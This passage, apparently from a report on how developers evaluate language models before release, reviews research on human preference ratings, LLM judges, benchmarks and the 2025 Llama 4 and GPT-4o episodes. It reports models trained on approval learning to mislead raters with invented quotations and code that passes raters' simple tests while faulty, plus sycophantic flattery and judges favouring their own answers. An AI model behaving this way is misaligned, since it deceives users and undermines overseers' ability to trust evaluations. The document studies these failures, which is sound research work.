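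The policy questions had no correct answers, so participants had little chance to see the difference in accuracy. The hidden instructions also changed the model's tone, so Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or how the model expressed it. In Cheng's experiments, whether the model's tone was warm or machine-like made no significant difference to quality ratings, which suggests that agreement itself matters. Higher approval didn't lead to better work, either. When 198 other people used the four versions for feedback on their emails, the final drafts were about equally good.

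The three studies are consistent if people dislike criticism more than they enjoy extra praise. The default GPT-5.4-mini already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time, so more flattery could do little to raise its ratings, while a less agreeable version was rated lower.

Paid raters usually judge replies to somebody else's prompt, which may make them less susceptible to flattery. In Bharadwaj's controlled pairs, people chose the more flattering version only about half the time. But Cheng's participants preferred approving replies even in disputes they had only imagined, so having no personal stake doesn't reliably prevent the bias.

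A separate test for sycophancy doesn't depend on whether raters enjoy an answer. One such test describes the same dispute from each side and counts how often the model tells both people they are in the right. Naveed and Fain found that the default version did this in 24.6% of 1,591 disputes and the extremely flattering version in 62.7%. But a single test won't catch every form of sycophancy. When users said they liked a piece of work, the default version gave it warmer feedback slightly more consistently than the extremely flattering version.

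### Answers trained to win approval

A model trained on human approval may learn to produce errors that people don't notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by having people judge answers from models before and after such training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

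People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers after training, but the models were barely more accurate. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer as correct.

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, with a reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, with a reward model built from public votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
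| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In a pilot study for the programming task, people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests. The researchers imitated them by rewarding the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. Passing those two tests had a correlation of 0.59 with human approval, compared with 0.49 for full correctness. After training, some faulty programs passed every test the raters wrote, and the code was harder to read. On the reading questions, the model made up more convincing quotations and statistics.

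The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds on average compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge the training part of this experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found that the model received only a short piece of each passage during training. For 86% to 88% of the questions, that piece didn't contain enough information to work out the answer. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could reward persuasive arguments but couldn't check whether they were correct.

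Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults and repeated the training for one of the reading set-ups, using a newer model and letting it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human tests, and they still think the risk is plausible. Their criticism makes the experiment poor evidence of how often ordinary training produces misleading models. But it largely leaves in place the finding that people accept many more of a model's mistakes, even when they are trying hard, if the model has learned to persuade without learning to be right.

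This is a particular problem for a preference gate, because many developers also train on human preferences. If raters overlook a kind of error during training, similar raters will probably overlook it again when they compare the candidate with the incumbent.

### What experts, time and search tools can fix

Raters without expertise can't recognise many errors, but expertise alone isn't enough. Before the approval training, the Python programmers in Wen's experiment still misjudged 31.3% of the programs. The readers misjudged more than 40% of the answers to two-option questions, where guessing would have given an error rate of 50%.

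Much of the readers' difficulty came from lack of time. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people well over ten minutes to read, but the readers had only three minutes. The correct answers came from panels of three to five people with no time limit. Some of what looks like a lack of expertise in a rating project may be the result of a tight deadline.

Giving raters more time makes each rating more expensive, so a team can probably do this only for a sample of answers. Search tools help only when a rater doubts a claim enough to look it up, and raters are less likely to doubt a confident answer. Evaluating code requires thorough tests that neither the model nor the raters have seen, and writing those tests takes skill.

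Experts are most useful on questions within their own field, but they may want things that ordinary users don't, such as technical terms or a full list of exceptions. A doctor can tell whether a dose is safe, but a patient is a better judge of whether the explanation is clear. It makes sense to ask the two groups different questions and keep their scores separate.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater short of time may paste both answers into a chatbot and submit its choice. The usual check looks for raters who disagree with the rest of the panel, so it could easily miss this. On the DICES conversations, GPT-4's safe-or-unsafe ratings correlated with the panel average at 0.59, better than about 81% of the individual raters, so someone who secretly copied GPT-4 would have looked like one of the better raters.

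If raters copy their verdicts from a chatbot, the ratings will include the chatbot's biases. Suppose people are evenly split between a candidate model and another model, but the chatbot chooses the candidate 75% of the time because the candidate uses more headings. If one rating in five comes from the chatbot, the candidate's win rate rises to 55%. Hiring more raters doesn't remove this bias if the same share of them use the same chatbot, because its errors repeat instead of cancelling out.

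Chatbots can also differ from people in consistent ways when judging safety. GPT-4 judged 27 of the DICES conversations safe when most of the panel considered them unsafe. In 17 of them, the user had asked for advice, often on medical, legal or financial matters, and the chatbot had given a harmless-looking reply. GPT-4 was more tolerant of such advice than the human raters.

A ban on raters using chatbots, like NVIDIA's, relies on their honesty unless someone enforces it. Software can block copying and pasting, but a rater can still photograph the screen with a phone. To detect chatbot use, a team can add test pairs on which chatbots and people are known to have different preferences, such as a plain answer and the same answer with needless formatting. These pairs will go out of date as chatbots change, and an honest rater may like the formatting. Supervised rating in an office is more secure,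 but it costs more and limits who can take part.

### When groups of raters disagree

Some disagreements between raters can't be settled by looking up facts. In one DICES conversation, a user asks why women straighten their hair, and the chatbot replies that many think it looks more beautiful, formal and "put together". One person may find this harmless, while another may find it insulting to people who wear their hair naturally.

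The DICES panel covered ten groups defined by race and gender, and every rater judged every conversation for harm, unfair bias, misinformation and two kinds of political problem. Movva and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which the groups' ratings differed significantly, and white men were more likely to rate conversations as safe.

Group membership explains only part of the disagreement, however. Movva and colleagues measured how closely each person's ratings correlated with GPT-4's. The correlations varied about as much within groups (standard deviations from 0.075 to 0.132) as across the whole panel (0.107). Agreement with GPT-4 did not differ significantly between groups, but the dataset was too small to rule out a difference. GPT-4 also couldn't predict which of two racial groups would find a conversation more unsafe, so prompting a model to predict a group's ratings is a poor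 substitute for collecting them from its members.

The usual ways of combining ratings can hide a group's objection. Suppose 15% of raters belong to a group in which 60% consider a reply unsafe, while 20% of everyone else does. Overall, 26% of raters object, so a majority vote of three random raters would rate the reply safe about five times in six.

A team can correct an unbalanced panel by recruiting raters from each demographic group in proportion to its share of users, or by giving more weight to ratings from under-represented groups. Neither method will remove a bias that the groups share. In Cheng's experiments, people rated sycophantic replies more highly whatever their demographic background, so a representative panel would probably have done the same.

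A team that weights ratings must also decide whom the panel should represent. Matching the panel to current users gives little say to people the product already serves badly, while weighting every group equally gives some individuals much more influence than others. Even a panel of 112 has only about 11 people in each of ten groups, so a group's verdict on a single conversation can be uncertain by as much as 30 percentage points either way. A group's results are more reliable across many conversations, and a team should look at each group's results separately before averaging everyone together.

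## How closely do benchmark scores track human ratings?

Benchmark scores and human ratings have different faults, but they might still rank models similarly. If they usually did, a developer could make most release decisions from benchmarks alone and pay people only for occasional checks.

### Four models and 160 benchmark scores

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, compared benchmark scores with human ratings for four of Meta's Llama 2 chat models from 2023, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Paid raters compared each model's conversations with GPT-3.5's on a seven-point scale, from strongly preferring Llama 2 to strongly preferring GPT-3.5. The 2,104 raters judged 11,291 single-turn exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations, with at least three people judging each comparison.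 The researchers averaged each model's ratings within each of 55 kinds of prompt, such as factual questions, career advice and poetry.

They also ran the models on standard tests of knowledge, reading, common sense, maths and coding, which gave 160 scores per model. For every benchmark and every kind of prompt, they calculated the correlation between the four models' benchmark scores and their average ratings.

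Most of the correlations were strongly positive. Parts of MMLU (a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects), including its questions on nutrition and sociology, were among the benchmarks that tracked ratings best. Another was a test of whether a model will follow an instruction that goes against its usual habits.

Ratings on safety prompts, however, tended to fall as benchmark scores rose, as did ratings on adversarial prompts about harmfulness or dishonesty. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may break safety rules more easily, or that existing safety benchmarks may be poor. Ratings for language assistance, such as help with grammar, and for open question answering had no clear relationship with most benchmarks.

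The researchers then fitted a weighted sum of all the benchmark scores to the ratings of three of the models and used it to predict the fourth model's ratings. They repeated this with each model left out in turn, and most predictions were close. In the paper's summary, they call benchmarks "surprisingly reliable predictors of human preferences", although they warn in the discussion that the sample is small.

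### How much can four models show?

Each correlation is based on four points, however many people rated the answers. The usual test of whether a correlation *r* could be due to chance calculates

*t* = *r*√(*n* − 2) / √(1 − *r*²)

With *n* = 4 models, a correlation must be above 0.95 or below −0.95 to reach the 5% significance threshold (|*t*| > 4.30). A correlation of 0.8 would be strong evidence of a relationship with 50 models, but it is weak evidence with four. If the benchmark scores and ratings were unrelated and roughly normally distributed, every correlation between −1 and 1 would be equally likely, and one in ten would exceed 0.8.

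Most of the study's 8,800 correlations (160 × 55) are positive, but they all come from the same four models. They are therefore far from independent, and their number makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Most of them could be positive simply because bigger models did better.

The four models belong to one family and differ mainly in size, so anything that increases with size will tend to correlate with their ratings. Each model's file size would probably have predicted the ratings quite well. To find out whether benchmark scores add any information beyond size, researchers would need to compare predictions from the scores with predictions from size alone, or test models of similar size that differ in training.

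The prediction test has the same weakness. With about 150 benchmarks and only three models to fit, infinitely many weightings match them perfectly. When the missing model is one of the middle sizes, a guess halfway between its neighbours might be just as accurate.

Schaeffer and colleagues also analysed the whole table of correlations and found three underlying dimensions. They interpret the main one as general ability and the others as subtler patterns, such as safety and specialised knowledge. However, data from only four models would have shown three dimensions at most, even if the benchmarks measured hundreds of unrelated abilities. This is because calculating an ordinary correlation involves subtracting the average of the four scores from each score. The results add up to zero, so any three of them determine the fourth.

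The study's ratings are fairly precise because each model's overall average draws on thousands of comparisons. Ordinary raters' judgments mostly matched standard benchmark scores for models that differed tenfold in size. The safety results come from the same four models, so they don't establish a general rule, but they are a good reason not to assume that a model with better benchmark scores will also get better safety ratings.

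### Why close models are harder to rank

A release candidate and the model it would replace are usually much closer in quality than the smallest and largest Llama 2 models. A benchmark that correlates strongly with human ratings across many models can still be unreliable for comparing two similar ones, because the correlation depends on how much the models vary in quality.

Suppose the human ratings of a large group of models have a standard deviation of 100 Elo points, and a benchmark correlates with them at 0.95. If a team uses the benchmark to predict one model's rating, the typical error is

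100 × √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 31 points

When the team compares two models, both predictions can be wrong, so the typical error in the predicted gap is 31 × √2, or about 44 points. If the benchmark predicts that the candidate is 100 points better than the incumbent, there is about a 99% chance that people will prefer the candidate. If it predicts a lead of 20 points, the chance is about 67%.

The same benchmark would correlate much less closely with human ratings in a group of similar models. If their ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points and the benchmark's errors stayed the same size, the correlation would be about 0.52.

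These figures apply when the benchmark's errors for the two models are independent. Two models from one developer may share some errors, which would cancel out and make the comparison more reliable. But if the developer has tuned the candidate to do well on the benchmark, the predicted lead will be too large.

*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of drop in practice. The study had an LLM judge compare 18 models' answers to two fixed sets of prompts, then checked the resulting rankings against public votes on Chatbot Arena. With GPT-4o as the judge, the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, was 0.88 on one set of prompts and 0.94 on the other.

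The researchers then looked only at pairs of models with similar Arena ratings. They left out pairs whose confidence intervals overlapped, so voters had clearly favoured one model in every remaining pair. Agreement still fell sharply for almost every judge. In one test with GPT-4o, the rank correlation fell by 0.25 for models about 40 Elo points apart, which means that roughly one more pair in eight was in the wrong order. Under the Elo formula, people would choose the higher-rated of two such models about 56% of the time, so a developer could easily face a gap of this size when it updates a model.

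### Some benchmarks track ratings better than others

*Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (Lillepalu and Alumäe, 2025) compares human ratings with scores on seven Estonian-language tests built from Estonian sources. For the ratings, volunteers compared 12 chat models' answers to 57 open-ended questions without seeing the models' names.

The models' human ratings correlated at 0.86 with their scores on school exam questions and at 0.80 with their scores on a test of finding the word for a definition. The correlation was 0.48 for grammar correction and 0.44 for news summaries. With 12 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the two lowest could be due to chance. The 0.86 correlation is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.56 to 0.96.

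A benchmark can evidently track users' ratings without resembling their requests, since few people ask a chatbot multiple-choice exam questions. Many people do ask for summaries, but the news summarization test tracked ratings poorly, probably because it relied on ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary.

Even the exam scores could mislead a team choosing between two particular models. GPT-4o got 90% on the exams, and Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, got 76%. But Gemma did better with the volunteers, averaging 0.64 across its comparisons, while GPT-4o averaged 0.55.

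Translated benchmarks may track human ratings particularly poorly. Lillepalu and Alumäe cite earlier research in which tests written for a language, such as a Chinese version of MMLU, correlated with human judgements at 0.68, while translated tests reached 0.47 to 0.49. In Korean, a locally written test correlated with people's ranking of models at 0.94, compared with 0.86 for a translated one.

A local benchmark can also reveal a decline in performance that English-speaking raters wouldn't see. Claude Sonnet 4 scored lower than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on all seven Estonian tests. The volunteers' comparison took place in March 2025 and didn't include the newer model, so it can't show whether Estonian users would have noticed the decline.

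### How well do LLM judges match people?

An LLM judge scores whole answers, so it should be able to follow human preferences more closely than an exam can. In the Estonian study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the same kind of comparisons as the volunteers, and its scores for the 12 models correlated at 0.94 with the volunteers' scores. But it rated GPT-4o slightly above Gemma 2 27B, and the volunteers had rated Gemma higher. Four models ranked two places away from their position in the human ranking.

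Agreement on individual answers varies greatly by task. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, had 11 language models repeat human judgements from 20 existing datasets, covering more than 70,000 items. The table shows some results for GPT-4o, which did best on average. The last column shows how well one person agreed with the combined human verdict, where the researchers could estimate it.

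| What the judge assessed | Measure | GPT-4o and people | One person and the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well answers follow instructions | Kappa | 0.84 | No estimate |
| Whether summaries are faithful to their source | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Quality of recipes | Rank correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| English–German translations from 2020 | Rank correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Quality of replies in conversations about a topic | Rank correlation | 0.26 | 0.56 |
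| Medical safety | Kappa | 0.01 | No estimate |
| Safety of DICES conversations, rated by crowdworkers | Kappa | −0.22 | 0.32 |

GPT-4o did about as well as a person on summaries and recipes, but its safety judgements were no better than chance. Its kappa on instruction following fell from 0.84 to 0.58 when the items were designed to mislead a judge.

Bavaresco and colleagues' DICES result conflicts with that of Movva and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.59 between GPT-4's ratings and the crowdworkers' average on the same 350 conversations. The two studies used different models, instructions and measures. Bavaresco and colleagues also replaced refusals with random answers, which would move agreement towards zero but not make it negative. A team that wants to use an LLM to judge safety should therefore test it, with the exact instructions it will be given, against people who know the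 team's guidelines.

All 11 models agreed more with non-experts than with experts when the judgements were scores on a scale. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up, while experts apply stricter criteria, though they call this speculative. The averages combine different datasets, so the experts may also have had harder tasks. Agreement was lower for machine-generated text than for human-written text, which is a problem for release tests, where all the answers are machine-generated.

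Those judges date from 2024, and some newer ones agree with experts almost as well as experts agree with each other on narrow tasks. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians and nine language models marked answers to medical questions as correct or incorrect. On the 200 questions that every physician marked, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the physicians' consensus at a kappa of 0.694. The average physician agreed with the other nine at 0.709. The remaining eight models scored between 0.327 and 0.616, so agreement with physicians depended heavily on which model was the judge.

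The physicians and the models could both see a reference answer, which makes the task easier than choosing between two good replies. But the models ran at their lowest available reasoning settings, and a stronger judge with more time to reason might do better.

Philipp and colleagues also found that judges tended to favour their own answers. Five of the nine judges had written some of the answers, and four of these marked their own answers correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. Judges also scored answers from a related model more leniently in five of six comparisons, by 4 to 12 points. This bias may partly cancel out when the candidate and the incumbent come from the same family. It is a greater risk when a developer uses its own model to compare a candidate with a rival's model, or uses the incumbent to judge its replacement.

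The physicians could decline to mark an answer if they lacked the expertise, and the median rate at which they declined rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash never declined, so a team couldn't rely on it to pick out the answers that need an expert.

Gao and colleagues found that the judges most accurate on individual comparisons weren't always the best at ranking models. The wording of the question also affects the ranking. Asking GPT-4o how much better one answer was, instead of just which was better, reduced its rank correlation with the public votes from 0.88 to 0.66 on one set of prompts. A team should therefore test a judge by having it rank models that people have already ranked, including some that people rated similarly.

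### When maintainers review code that passed its tests

Judging code seems to depend less on taste than judging chat, because software can run code and check the result. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares these automated checks with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written changes for problems in SWE-bench Verified, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each change.

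The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so their standards were strict or inconsistent. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68. This reduced the average gap between the benchmark score and the approval rate from 34.9 to 24.2 percentage points. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

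Some of the rejected code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Other changes broke another part of the program, or passed the tests for the reported problem without properly fixing it.

The results for successive Claude models come closest to a release decision. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of the 95 problems and Claude Opus 4 passed on 60, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of Opus 4's changes. Much of the newly passing code fell short on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 63, only three more than Opus 4, but its code was better. On the benchmark alone, Opus 4 looks like a clear improvement and Sonnet 4.5 a negligible one, while the maintainers' reviews suggest roughly the reverse.

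GPT-5 passed on 61 problems, almost the same as Opus 4, but METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. The test scores did not show this difference, though it is uncertain with around 60 reviewed changes per model.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas programmers normally revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, and current models are much stronger, so the gap may be different now. METR found weak signs that the gap was widening, by 9.6 points a year, but these disappeared when METR included only models that were the best available when they were released.

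Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular fix, which can make them too strict for other solutions. METR's maintainers reviewed some changes that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution. OpenAI's audit found far more faults, but it covered only problems that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests are likely to be more common. As models improve, faulty tests will probably account for a growing share of their remaining failures.

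### When professionals grade finished work

METR suspects that other automatically scored benchmarks also overstate how useful models are at work. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, avoids part of this problem by using human graders. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and require real products such as reports, spreadsheets and presentations. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, an expert in the field ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a human professional.

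The first GDPval results, from 2025, covered 220 tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks*. In updated results, the best model won or tied about 74%. OpenAI didn't report a GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article.

These figures seem to conflict with the EuroExec study, in which business experts usually ranked a human answer above every model's. Counting ties in the model's favour may explain part of the difference, and the tasks also differ. A team that wants to know how professionals will rate its candidate model therefore needs graders from its customers' field, judging work on the kind of task those customers do.

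GDPval scores also depend heavily on file type. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14% on plain text tasks, compared with 46% for PDFs, 45% for spreadsheets and 48% for presentations. GPT-5 got 22% on plain text and 36% on spreadsheets. OpenAI gives no reason for the differences. Professional-looking files may have impressed the graders, or the plain text tasks may have been harder for the models.

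The graders' comments suggest that appearance had some influence on their ratings. Claude Opus 4.1 was especially strong on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at accuracy, following instructions and calculation. A benchmark with an answer key would reward GPT-5's strengths and give Claude no credit for a well-designed slide, yet the professionals put Claude first. Their ranking is useful to a company whose customers send finished presentations to clients, but it could lead a company whose customers only need correct figures to choose the wrong model.

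## How did good preference ratings mislead two launches in April 2025?

In April 2025, Meta and OpenAI each launched a model with good ratings from the public, and both launches went badly. Meta had earned its rating with a version of Llama 4 that it didn't release. Users liked the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered them.

### The Llama 4 that people voted for

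Meta's rating came from Chatbot Arena, a public voting site that was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. Visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, and the site turns their votes into Bradley–Terry scores. Because visitors write their own questions, there is no answer key to leak, so the site appealed to people who no longer trusted fixed benchmarks.

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in the first weekend of April. Its announcement, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, said that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1,417 points. That score put it second on the leaderboard. But the downloadable version of Maverick was different, and by 12 April it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

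LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version. The model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, and often contained emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference".

The site also has a style control setting, which adjusts scores for features such as length and formatting. With this setting on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth, but it still ranked far above the released version. Either the two versions also differed in substance, or voters liked something the setting doesn't adjust for, such as a friendly tone.

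Ranking 32nd doesn't mean the released Maverick was a bad model. The Decoder points out that the gaps between models were often marginal, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released version 15th of 101 models at launch on an index of benchmark results. Maverick did very poorly on one test of long stories, scoring 28.1% at 120,000 tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%. Even so, the benchmarks gave a more realistic picture of the released model than second place on Chatbot Arena did.

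heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site's rules didn't expressly forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But Meta didn't say that the score was for a different model from the one it was giving away. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied that the company had trained on test questions and blamed the uneven quality on early technical problems.

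*Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions of its models to raise its benchmark scores. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, also told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

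The votes may not have influenced Meta's decision to release Maverick, since the company used them to advertise it. But a team that relied on such a score to approve a release would approve one version and release another. A human rating applies only to the version that people rated, so a team that later retrains the model or changes its standing instructions needs new ratings.

### Publishing the best of many scores

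At the end of April 2025, researchers, some of them at the rival developer Cohere, published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critique of Chatbot Arena. Their main complaint was that developers could test several unreleased versions of a model under invented names, see how each one scored, and publish a score only for the version they chose to release. LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

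The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google and one from the startup Reka in votes they collected between January and March 2025. They found none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 versions on the site's leaderboard for image tasks, for a total of 43. The researchers couldn't see how any of these versions had scored.

Choosing the highest of several scores exaggerates a model's quality even if nobody cheats. Suppose a developer tests *N* equally good versions. Each measured score is the true score plus a random error, with standard error *σ*. On average, the highest score will be too high by *c*(*N*) × *σ*, where

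*c*(*N*) = ∫ *N* *x* *φ*(*x*) *Φ*(*x*)^(*N*−1) d*x*

Here *φ* is the standard normal curve, and *Φ*(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below *x*. The integral is the average of the largest of *N* such values. With a win rate near 50%, the standard error is about 11 Elo points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000.

| Equally good versions tested | Average excess in the best score, in standard errors | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
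|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

An excess of 22 points would make a candidate appear to beat an equally good incumbent about 53% of the time. A company could make the same mistake without a public leaderboard if it rated 27 versions in its own tests, picked the winner and reported its first score to whoever approves the release.

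Real versions also differ in quality, so the winner's lead is usually part luck and part improvement. If the true scores have a standard deviation of *τ*, the winner will score about *c*(*N*) × √(*τ*² + *σ*²) above the average version, and luck will make up a share *σ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²) of that lead. With *τ* and *σ* both at 11 points, the best of 27 versions would lead the average by about 31 points, and half of that lead would disappear in a new test.

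The researchers tried this on the live site by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling the site that they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The gap between the identical copies is about 1.1 times its standard error, which is ordinary noise. The gap between the larger versions is about 2.2 times its standard error, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring one.

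Luck can't plausibly explain most of the 30 places between the two versions of Maverick. An excess of 22 points would move a model only a few places on the text leaderboard, if it has about the same effect there as it did among these image models.

New votes would remove the luck but not any bias that voters share. If voters favour longer answers and friendlier replies, a developer that picks the most popular of 27 versions will tend to pick a long-winded, friendly one.

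### Who gets the votes and the data

The critique also found that the site showed some developers' models much more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while Reka's highest figure was 3.3%. The researchers estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received a combined 29.7%.

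More appearances give a model a more precise score. They also give its developer more of the site's questions, which are useful because some are asked again. Users repeated 7.3% of the December 2024 questions word for word in January 2025.

To see how much such data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, taking 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples from the site. They tested the copies on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copies' win rates against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rose with the share of site data, from 23.5% to 42.7% to 49.9%. Their scores on MMLU, an academic multiple-choice test, did not improve, at 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

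The researchers also criticized how the site retired models. It listed 47 as retired, but they found 205 more that it had almost stopped showing without an announcement. Once voters no longer see a model, its score depends on old questions, and the share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking of all four.

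A company would make the same mistake if it compared a candidate model's score on this month's prompts with its current model's score from a year ago, because the difference could come from a change in the prompts.

### LMArena's reply

LMArena thanked the researchers for some of their recommendations and disputed many of their claims.

| Criticism | LMArena's answer |
|---|---|
| Private testing can raise a score by 100 points or more | That number came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. The real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it disappears as new votes arrive |
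| Identical models received different scores | Their confidence intervals overlap |
| Large developers get special treatment | Any developer can submit as many versions as the site can handle. Cohere had tested nine in 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI |
| The site had an unstated policy on private tests | The policy had been public since 1 March 2024 |
| Only 8.8% of the models on the leaderboard are open | The figure is 40.9% with open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma included |
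| Data from the site can improve performance by 112% | The experiment used Arena-Hard, which has an LLM judge and no human votes |

On sampling, LMArena confirmed that it shows the best models more often, and said this gives visitors a better experience.

LMArena is right about the size of the effect. For 50 equally good versions with 3,000 votes each, the formula above gives a gain of 14 points, or slightly less if some votes are ties. This is close to LMArena's figure of 11. The critique's figures are inconsistent. Its summary reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, but its detailed account of the simulation reports about 50 points from twenty.

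The researchers argued that a developer can benefit from noise by submitting the same model twice and publishing the higher score. Overlapping confidence intervals are expected in that case, so LMArena's answer about the identical copies does not address their argument.

The bias also fades more slowly than the reply suggests. If the site pools old and new votes, a score that is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes will still be about 7 points too high after another 2,000. A 7-point error matters little to someone choosing a chatbot, but it could decide a close contest for first place.

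Even a rule that applies equally to everyone favors the developers with the most versions to test. LMArena says finding a developer's best model is part of what a good benchmark should do. That helps developers, but leaderboard readers also need to know how many versions the developer tested.

### New rules and a paid service

Under its 2025 policy, LMArena marked a privately tested model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in, but only if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. In September 2025 the site broadened the rule, adding a "preliminary" label for every model that voters first tested anonymously, however many versions there were, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. The site also began a public list of retired models in June 2025, according to its *Chatbot Arena Policy*.

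The April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* directly address what happened with Llama 4. A developer that wants a public score before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs from the one tested, Arena removes the score until it can test the released model.

Developers can still test several private versions, and can withdraw one before its rating settles. Arena shares the results with them privately. The preliminary label stays until a model has "enough" new votes, but the 2026 policy doesn't give a number.

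Private testing has also become part of a large business. LMArena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and by 2025 it had run more than 300 tests of unreleased models, according to its own *Celebrating Community Impact*. In September 2025, it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service for developers and other companies, which covers unreleased models. Customers get a detailed analysis of the community's feedback, samples of the underlying data to check, and an agreed delivery date.

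*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the service was bringing in $100 million a year by June 2026, although the chief executive acknowledged that this revenue depends on how much customers use the service. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, up from $1.7 billion in January (IT之家, *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026).

Arena sells evaluations to some of the developers it ranks. It has promised to use the same method for every model regardless of commercial interests, and the payments don't prove that its rankings are biased. For a release decision, the detailed analysis is probably more useful than the public rank, because it can show which users dislike a candidate and on what tasks.

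Arena has also added an alignment ranking, based on whether a model takes actions nobody asked for, attributes facts or statements to the wrong source, or falsely claims to have finished a task. Voters who see one polished answer could easily miss these faults.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's launch is closer to a case of preference ratings failing as a release check, because the company says users' approval decided it. OpenAI rolled out the GPT-4o update on 24 and 25 April 2025, and users soon posted examples of its flattery. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) reports that she asked ChatGPT for feedback on an outline and it called her material "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer".

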